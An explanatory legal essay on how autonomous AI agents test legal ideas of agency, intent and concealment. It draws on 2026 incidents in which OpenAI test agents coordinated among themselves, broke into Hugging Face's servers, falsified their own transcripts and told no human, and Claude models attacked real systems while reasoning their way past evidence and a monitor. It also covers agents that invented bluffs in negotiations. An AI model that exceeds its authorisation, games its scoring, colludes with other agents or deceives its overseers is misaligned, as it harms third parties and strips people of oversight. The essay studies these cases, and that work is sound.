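# How Artificial General Intelligence Would Test Legal Assumptions about Agency, Planning and Concealment

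## What the law assumes about those who act

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, including long tasks that it carries out without supervision. Definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes as an example of what several leading AI companies say they are trying to build. The important word for lawyers is "autonomous", because courts have plenty of experience with powerful tools but much less with tools that decide for themselves what to do next.

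Some AI systems, called AI agents, can already pursue a goal by planning and taking actions themselves. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the job into steps, such as choosing a place, finding a room and keeping to a budget, and then books the flights and the hotel through a web browser.

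Older software could also act unattended, such as by trading shares. But Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that such software had a finite set of possible responses, which an engineer could in principle write down. Developers now build AI agents on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. These models can produce any sentence, so nobody can list in advance what an agent built on one might do.

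An experiment by Gervais and Nay in *The Phantom Agent* illustrates what "pursuing a goal" can look like in practice. They asked an AI agent to set up a small web service with a login system, and sabotaged it while it worked with missing software, locked files and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever just repeated a failed command, and tried another approach instead. Gervais and Nay do not take this as proof of a mind, since "goal" and "plan" describe how the system behaves and leave open whether it experiences anything.

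Every AI agent has a developer, who trains or builds the system, and an operator, who puts it to work. These are people or companies, and sometimes one company does both.

### The law's own agents

Lawyers use the word "agent" differently, to mean a person who acts for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, adds that both must consent to the arrangement and that the agent owes the principal loyalty. Calling this person a "legal agent" helps avoid confusion with other kinds of agent.

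Desai and Riedl illustrate the difference with an example. At three in the afternoon, you hand your assistant a document and tell them it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. You then get on the phone, so the assistant can't ask you anything. They choose an overnight courier for $150, although two others would have charged $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, because a reasonable person with those instructions could believe that you would accept the price. If the assistant paid, you must reimburse them. The assistant owes you loyalty and care, and you can sue if they breach either duty.

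If you give the same instruction to an AI agent that has your credit card details, it may well choose the same courier, but you have no legal agent. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program cannot be one because it cannot hold rights or owe duties, and compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine. The courier still gets paid, but the law treats you as someone who used a tool. The official commentary to the Restatement also treats programs as instruments of their users, though Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that it adds the qualification "at present".

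### Persons, attribution and the guilty mind

DeMott's reason depends on what counts as a legal person, which is anything that can legally hold rights and duties and appear in court in its own name. Humans and companies qualify, and the Law Commission also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. AI systems do not qualify, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, though scholars disagree about whether legislatures should change that.

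A company cannot act physically, so courts need rules of attribution, which treat an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. If your assistant signs a courier's form on your behalf, these rules make the contract yours.

States of mind matter most in criminal law. Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that an offence requires. Criminal statutes once relied on words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, replaces these words with four defined terms. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five US states whose provisions on mental states show the Code's influence.

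Suppose a roofer is throwing broken tiles into a skip beside the pavement, and a tile injures a passer-by.

- If she aimed at him, the injury was her conscious object and she acted purposely.
- If she had nothing against anybody but tipped a whole barrow of tiles over a crowded bus stop to save time, she acted knowingly, because she was aware that an injury was practically certain.
- If she knew that people came past now and then, thought about it and threw without looking, she was reckless. The risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do.
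- If pedestrians never crossed her mind, though they should have, she was negligent, provided that this lapse too was a gross one.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require the roofer to have intended something or been aware of it. Negligence requires only that she failed to notice a risk she should have noticed. For the minor offences that the Code calls violations, a court usually need not consider her state of mind at all.

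The falling tile can also expose the roofer to several kinds of legal action at once. In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish her and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, the passer-by sues for compensation and has to show only that his version is more likely than not. Ordinary carelessness is usually enough to make her liable. The homeowner may have a claim in contract if the roofer promised to finish by Friday and did not, and her state of mind rarely matters to that claim. A safety inspector can also impose a regulatory penalty because she put no barrier round the skip, even if no tile ever hits anyone.

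AI has already produced overlaps of this sort. Lawyers in several countries have filed documents citing cases that an AI system made up. According to the Law Commission, a lawyer who does this almost certainly breaches professional rules, may be liable for negligence, and risks contempt of court. How much difficulty an AI agent causes depends greatly on the kind of liability. A prosecutor who must prove intent has a serious problem if no human intended the act, while a customer whose contract was broken may have little difficulty.

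### Three assumptions

Under these rules lie some beliefs about who acts and how, which lawmakers seldom had reason to spell out.

On agency, the law assumes that every act can be traced to a legal person who can understand a rule and suffer a sanction. In the *Model Penal Code*, an "act" is a "bodily movement", and the actor is a human being or, where relevant, a company or association. There is always somebody whose liability a court can sensibly consider, although, as the Law Commission observes, plenty of harm leaves nobody liable even when no AI is involved.

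Kolt shows that legal philosophers have relied on different assumptions about those who act. John Austin, writing in 1832, described laws as commands backed by a threat of punishment. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about material consequences. That approach works on people with something to lose. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, thought it left out a good deal, because in a healthy legal system people also use the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, which takes understanding and a degree of acceptance.

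An AI agent fits neither account well. It has no liberty or savings to lose. People could delete or modify it, but Kolt finds it unclear whether that prospect would deter it. Kolt also considers it an open question whether researchers can build a system that treats the law as binding on itself.

Gervais and Nay think that the law depends less on human minds than it seems to, although they grant that its doctrines developed when only humans could act intentionally. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, and hold people to bargains that they privately meant as a joke. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the owner said he had never been serious. Gervais and Nay treat intent as a device for allocating responsibility, which courts can use without settling what mental states a machine has, if any. This answers half of the problem well, but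 a court that treats an AI agent's conduct as intentional must still decide who should pay or be punished. Gervais and Nay look to the humans and companies behind the system.

The law also assumes, though less explicitly in its statutes, that plans come from human minds, which are short of time, limited in number and not very good at coordinating. Someone planning a fraud that needs fifty people has to recruit all fifty, and each of them has to sleep, wants a share and might go to the police. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for the way people decide on limited information and settle for what is good enough. Kolt notes that officials work under the same limits, which is one reason they catch only some offenders. Until now, offenders and officials have worked at roughly the same pace.

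That may not last. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has described a possible "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which many AI models work together and finish weeks-long tasks without supervision. A principal is supposed to monitor a legal agent and step in when necessary. Kolt doubts that this kind of monitoring can keep up with AI agents that act at great speed and scale, sometimes in ways that no human would expect. AI agents do have limits, but different ones from those that legislators had in mind. Desai and Riedl stress that software also acts on incomplete information, and that designers can rarely specify a goal completely.

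Lawyers assume that concealment involves a person who knows the secret, has a motive for keeping it, and can answer questions about it. To prove perjury in England, for example, a prosecutor must show that the witness knew or believed the statement was false. Investigators look for whoever stood to gain and question that person. If an official turns down an application, a court can find out which factors counted by asking the official. A judge can ask an AI system the same question, but the Law Commission warns that the system's answer may not be a reliable account of how it reached the result. When an AI agent hides what it does, there may be no human who knows the truth or wanted it hidden.

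Nobody can discover a human witness's reasons by examining their synapses either, as the Law Commission concedes, and some scholars complain of a double standard. But human witnesses know they can go to prison for lying, which gives their testimony a value that a program's explanation of itself lacks.

### Employees, companies, animals and machines

This might be less novel than it sounds. Courts have long dealt with actors that resemble AI agents in some way, and they have working assumptions about each kind.

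Employees have ideas of their own and do not always follow instructions, but their employer is still liable for torts they commit within the scope of their employment. That liability stops when an employee goes on what lawyers call a "frolic", an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable to an employee on a frolic, so a user cannot escape responsibility by making that comparison.

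American courts have convicted companies of crimes for more than a century, although companies have neither bodies nor minds. The courts attribute to the company what its people did and knew, and sometimes add together what several employees knew separately. English courts are generally stricter and look for a relevant individual whose actions and state of mind they can attribute to the company, though some offences work differently. Both approaches base the company's guilt on what human beings did and thought.

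Animals act on their own initiative but cannot understand a statute or pay damages, so the law holds their keepers liable. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A dog's owner traditionally faced strict liability only after learning that that dog was dangerous.

The user of an automatic machine bears the consequences of its operation, including faults that neither the user nor the designer foresaw. American statutes also recognise contracts that computer programs make without a human watching. According to Gervais and Nay, the necessary intent lies in the decision to use the program.

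A difficulty is new only if none of these models covers it, and many difficulties will turn out to be old. If an AI agent orders a thousand pizzas by mistake, a worry that Desai and Riedl report, the law can treat it as a faulty machine, which leaves the user with a problem. If it ignores an instruction in order to finish a job faster, it resembles a disobedient employee, and employers routinely pay for the harm such employees cause. An AI agent that works for weeks towards something nobody asked for, and writes false reports about it, is harder to place. Unlike a typewriter, it has aims, and unlike a dog, it writes reports. A lawyer can cross-examine an employee, and at least one person knows a company's secrets, but the same may not be true of the agent.

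A court hearing such a case must first establish what happened, such as how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests in July 2026. It must next decide whose act that was and whose state of mind counts, then when a plan became a legal wrong and who caused the harm. If the system concealed what it was doing, the court must also decide what follows from that and how anyone can prove the concealment. Lawmakers then have to consider which rules to change, whether for the people behind AI systems or for the systems themselves, and which legal concepts to revise first.

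## What AI agents have already done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no human had asked them to. The intrusion is unusually well documented and involved planning, persistence and some attempted concealment, so lawyers can use it to test their doctrines against a real case.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and OpenAI published a longer technical report alongside it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

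### The task OpenAI set

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Each AI agent received software with a particular weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". The agents had instructions to use only that weakness and a warning that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have spoiled the measurement. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have cut the agent off from the internet and the other agents.

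Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. This was unintentional, as it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. A human tester would presumably have reported eventually that the exercise was faulty, but these agents rarely gave up. Of the tasks they later discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

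About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents.

OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and METR's findings support this. As far as METR could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task. But once they were in contact with each other, they received orders from other AI agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the agents might have followed these orders because of their training in teamwork.

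### Six days in July

OpenAI started the tests on 7 July and ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could leave messages on an internal service that all the agents shared, so it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

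The agents found a shortcut to the correct flags almost immediately. METR believes they could have submitted these for a perfect score. But some of them had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent most of the next few days trying to get around one, including by breaking into another company.

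On 9 July, an agent with a large remaining computing budget took over the first agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed parts of them on to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. The agents developed rules for sharing equipment, including "holds" and "vetoes", though they sometimes ignored these rules and quarrelled. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. One agent with plenty of budget left was reluctant to do this, but wrote "Sacrifice rational" after others pressed it.

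The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents thought the company's servers might hold clues about the scoring program. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. By the next morning the agents were extracting files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. METR looked at 533 agents that were already established on the message board when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part altogether.

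On 12 July the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with some private data. They had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

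Early that morning a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, had stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, after an alert about other agents that had been breaking into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July.

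### What the agents wrote as they did it

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. In this case, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a human hacker had left notes like these, prosecutors would want to use them in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal statute against unauthorised access to computers. How much weight a court should give to a model's chain of thought is a difficult question of evidence.

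METR found no agent that had concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task, but it searched only samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for this. It also had an AI system classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one motive per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scoring program, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents or something similar. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

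Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another agent proposed sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email to ask for access, but dropped the plan when a second agent vetoed it as social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people. Neither seems to have objected to the hacking itself. A different agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

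No agent told a human about the problem. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six. Some of them wrote that reporting was not their task, or that there was no user to notify. Others raised the problem on the message board, apparently treating the other agents as the proper authority.

Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own conduct. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsifications it found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts METR was reading.

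In the cases that METR examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring program. They often wrote about getting past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of an aim to deceive people. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face, where one agent submitted malicious code to a private repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. That label would have misled any engineer who glanced at the code.

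### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report shows that the agents had been doing similar things for two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the shared internal service asking for a file it could not reach. Other agents began to find such notes the next day. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

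On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. This time responders found evidence of a serious compromise. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

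According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not appreciate its significance. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary says that they "should have". The summary's wording would better support a negligence claim.

OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing systems it should not have touched. Both behaviors became more common as training went on. OpenAI apparently learned this only after the intrusion, so the finding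 is weaker evidence of what the company knew in July than the alarm of 27 June is.

### What the investigators could not see

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The review also could not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

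The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. Some transcripts break off early and none has timestamps for the actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence. They think it unlikely that they missed more skilful tampering, because they would have expected to find some half-successful attempts as well, but they cannot rule it out.

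Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and, once, describing a plainly deceptive act much too kindly. METR has no evidence that the agents lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

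OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it let METR quote only thirty extracts from the agents' chains of thought. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A court would want to hear from witnesses with fewer constraints. Still, OpenAI concedes most of the central facts, even though they are against its interest.

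### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, it reported a fourth incident, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

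All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it must be part of the exercise.
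- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.
- An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
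- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about what the incidents meant, and thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

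The change came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the surrounding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

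Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It also found "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness is narrower because it requires awareness of the risk. It is doubtful that Mythos 5 was "aware" of anything in the Code's sense, and Anthropic's experiments do not settle the question. They do show that what a model writes about its beliefs can be a poor guide to what it will do.

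The four incidents lack some of the worst features of the OpenAI case. Anthropic found no coordination between AI agents, no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. A system can also mislead its overseers without trying to hide anything. When Anthropic ran one type of monitoring software on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the whole thing as a simulation. No one could rely on the victims to raise the alarm either. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

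Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which the model's internet access was deliberate, not the result of a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that it had given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test and that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic modelled on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time.

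### Persistence and bluffing in the laboratory

Real incidents are messy and impossible to repeat exactly, so controlled experiments make it easier to see whether AI agents routinely persist and deceive.

Gervais and Nay ran the fifty sabotaged software tasks described earlier, in which the AI agent never switched to a different goal. Surprisingly, the agent succeeded more often when all four kinds of sabotage struck at once than when the sabotage was mild. They suggest that mild sabotage encouraged it to patch its existing approach, while severe sabotage forced it to start again with a new one, sometimes in another programming language. In some of the runs where it gave up, the agent had already written complete, usable code that the sabotaged computer could not run. Gervais and Nay compare this to criminal attempts, where a person can have a purpose even if circumstances make success impossible.

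Gervais and Nay's other experiment is more troubling for anyone who plans to let an AI agent do business for them. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence, one for the buyer and one for the seller. They told the buyer's agent to keep the cost down, preserve flexibility and get access to the source code, and the seller's agent to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. They supplied no contract templates or advice on tactics. The agents reached agreement in all hundred negotiations, usually in under half the exchanges allowed, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

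Human negotiators often say "that's the most I can spend," and a model trained on human writing may simply be copying them. This explanation suggests that the agents can bluff without an elaborate scheme, but it would not help a customer who relied on a false statement.

Both experiments have limits, some of which Gervais and Nay acknowledge. The experiments tested a few behaviours under artificial conditions, so the results can't be generalised to all AI systems. Claude Code, an AI system, built and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as a further illustration of AI autonomy, but it also means that a possibly unreliable system evaluated the work of AI agents, a problem METR also had. Nay also heads a company that sells legal tools for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

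The perfect record on goals comes from a short, well-defined task that the AI agent worked on alone. In the July 2026 intrusion, by contrast, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access for the group. One of them wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A lawyer could reasonably cite Gervais and Nay to show that an AI agent will keep pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, but not to show that its goal will stay the same for days among other agents.

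The intrusion gives some idea of how agents affect one another. OpenAI names four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to it: cheating to get a better score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting other agents' goals. Once the agents were in contact, their messages began to influence how they reasoned and acted, though some agents read the message board and disengaged.

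The intrusion suggests that contact with other agents can cause misconduct, but does not prove it, because this was not a controlled experiment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the chance that an agent would join the message board and the attack could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it did. Such agents might have cheated more even without contact with others. Recruitment was easier than it would be for a human fraudster. Several hundred AI agents joined the attack within hours, without payment, and none reported it.

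### What AGI would add

None of these systems was AGI, and the conditions were unusual because the developers were testing hacking ability and had removed safeguards that their customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that it uses for ordinary customers. The agents also made basic mistakes. OpenAI's agents misunderstood how their test worked, got in one another's way, and never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for. All the goals in these cases can be traced to a task that a human set, even if the agents strayed far from it. Nothing here suggests that a system had formed a long-term objective of its own and was hiding it.

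The longest plans in these cases lasted a few days, but an AGI could keep one going for months, through many steps that each look innocent. These agents were expert at hacking, while an AGI would probably also be competent in finance, law and persuasion. It might rent servers, set up companies or hire people who don't know what they are working on. It would probably make fewer mistakes and so leave fewer clues.

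People would probably supervise an AGI less closely than they supervise today's agents. They will want to give it long jobs so that they do not have to watch it, and they already struggle to keep up with the agents they have. METR's investigators could not read the record of a single week without AI help. If an AGI worked for a year across a whole company, its employer might have to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to find out what it had done.

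## Whose act it was

Hugging Face cannot sue the AI agents that broke into its servers in July 2026, because none of them is a legal person. A court would have to attribute their acts to a person or company it can summon. OpenAI is easy to identify in that case because it trained the models, set the task and ran the agents. Other cases will have more candidates. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the deputy head of GovTech Singapore, a government agency, lists the company that built the model, the one that built the tools around it, the cloud host, the business that deployed it and the user. Each of them controls only part of what happens.

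If courts regard an AI system as a tool, its acts belong to whoever uses it. If they regard it as something like an employee, they ask whether the principal authorised the act or is liable for it anyway. Legislatures could also make the system a legal person, so that its acts would be its own.

### Tools and their users

The tool rule is the simplest, and commercial law has relied on it for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody on either side knew about it. Despite the name, these programs are not legal agents, so if your program agrees to buy a hundred chairs from mine, the contract is between you and me. As Chesterman points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), legislatures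 made such contracts binding without recognising machines as persons.

The rule protects people who deal with someone else's software. They don't have to find out how it works, and its owner can't avoid responsibility when it makes an expensive mistake. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for the chatbot on its website. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It told him to book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. That was wrong, and the airline refused to pay.

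Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes the tribunal's summary of the airline's defence that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been remarkable even if a human clerk had given the advice, since companies routinely answer for what their clerks tell customers. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so it carries limited weight as a precedent.

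The chatbot was doing the job that Air Canada had given it, though it did the job badly. *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) concerned software that acts on other people's websites. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon using the customer's account. Amazon withdrew permission and tried to block the assistant, and Perplexity allegedly disguised it to get past the block. Amazon sued under the CFAA, the federal computer-access statute.

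In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held that users' permission was not enough to let a rival social network enter their Facebook accounts once Facebook had told it to stop. On that reasoning, an AI agent needs permission from both the customer and Amazon.

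The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the customer had. It did not decide whether a customer's permission covers the customer's AI agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be.

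The judges reached this conclusion partly because Comet's assistant runs on the customer's own computer, and Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make customers criminals for asking an assistant to do their shopping. Courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

The ruling is narrow. It concerned a preliminary order, and the case has gone back to the district court. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give AI developers some protection. However, if customers are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon could pursue them. The court noted that Amazon can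 still restrict its customers through its terms of service.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, doubts that the court's reliance on where the software runs will last. AI companies increasingly run agents on their own servers, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining entry. The same purchase could then be the customer's act or the company's, depending on the location of a computer the customer never sees. Wu would look instead at whose task the agent was doing. The company should share the customer's permission while the agent does what the customer asked, but should need separate permission if it uses the visit for a project of its own.

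Wu's test is better than asking where the computer is, but it treats every errand as either the customer's or the company's. The Business Times gives an example that fits neither. A woman tells her AI assistant to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into it, exposing other people's personal information. According to its written reasoning, it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

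If the assistant is only a tool, then she hacked the server, even though she was asleep at the time. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intended to, and the people whose data leaked would have trouble showing that she was careless to ask for a place in a class. The tool rule makes the act hers, but the victims may still have nobody to sue. The rule works well for contracts, where courts seldom ask about fault, but much less well for injuries.

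### Borrowing the rules for legal agents

Agency law may offer a better answer because courts developed it for helpers who choose their own methods. A program cannot currently be a legal agent, but judges could apply the same rules by analogy. In an overview on Mondaq, a law firm expects judges to ask whether the person or company that deployed an AI agent had authorised what it did.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, including what the instructions imply. With an AI agent, a court could look at the user's commands and permission settings. If the user has repeatedly let the agent do a certain kind of task, that may imply permission to continue. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. A company that puts an AI agent on its sales page may have to honour the agent's offers, even if the company had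 privately told the agent not to make any. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the benefits.

These rules don't help much with the midnight hacking. Under the Restatement, actual authority includes acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, and an AI agent fixed on its goal might think that hacking qualified. But the test, as in Desai and Riedl's example of the overnight courier, is what the assistant could reasonably believe its principal wanted, and no assistant could reasonably believe that she wanted a break-in. Apparent authority is irrelevant, because the server's owner had never dealt with her or relied on anything she did. She could ratify the hacking, but only if she learns in the morning how she got her place and decides to keep it.

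An employer's liability for its employees' acts is more promising because it doesn't depend on whether the employer authorized them. If a delivery driver speeds to finish a round on time and causes an accident, the employer has to pay, even if it had forbidden speeding. An AI agent that breaks its instructions to achieve the goal it was given is not on a "frolic" (acting for purposes of its own) either, since it is still serving its employer's purpose.

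Hugging Face could make this argument against OpenAI. The agents attacked its servers to find out how to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI might reply that it wanted an honest measurement, which the attack defeated. But a salesman who cheats to meet a target is still selling for his employer, and nearly all the attacking agents that METR examined were interested in the test's scoring program. The argument would be harder to make about the agents that abandoned their own tasks to help the group.

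The analogy between an AI system and an employee has a technical flaw. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a tort. An AI system owes no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a tort, and its employer has nothing to answer for. A judge could overcome this by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. That is a modest legal fiction, but some judges would prefer to leave it to the legislature.

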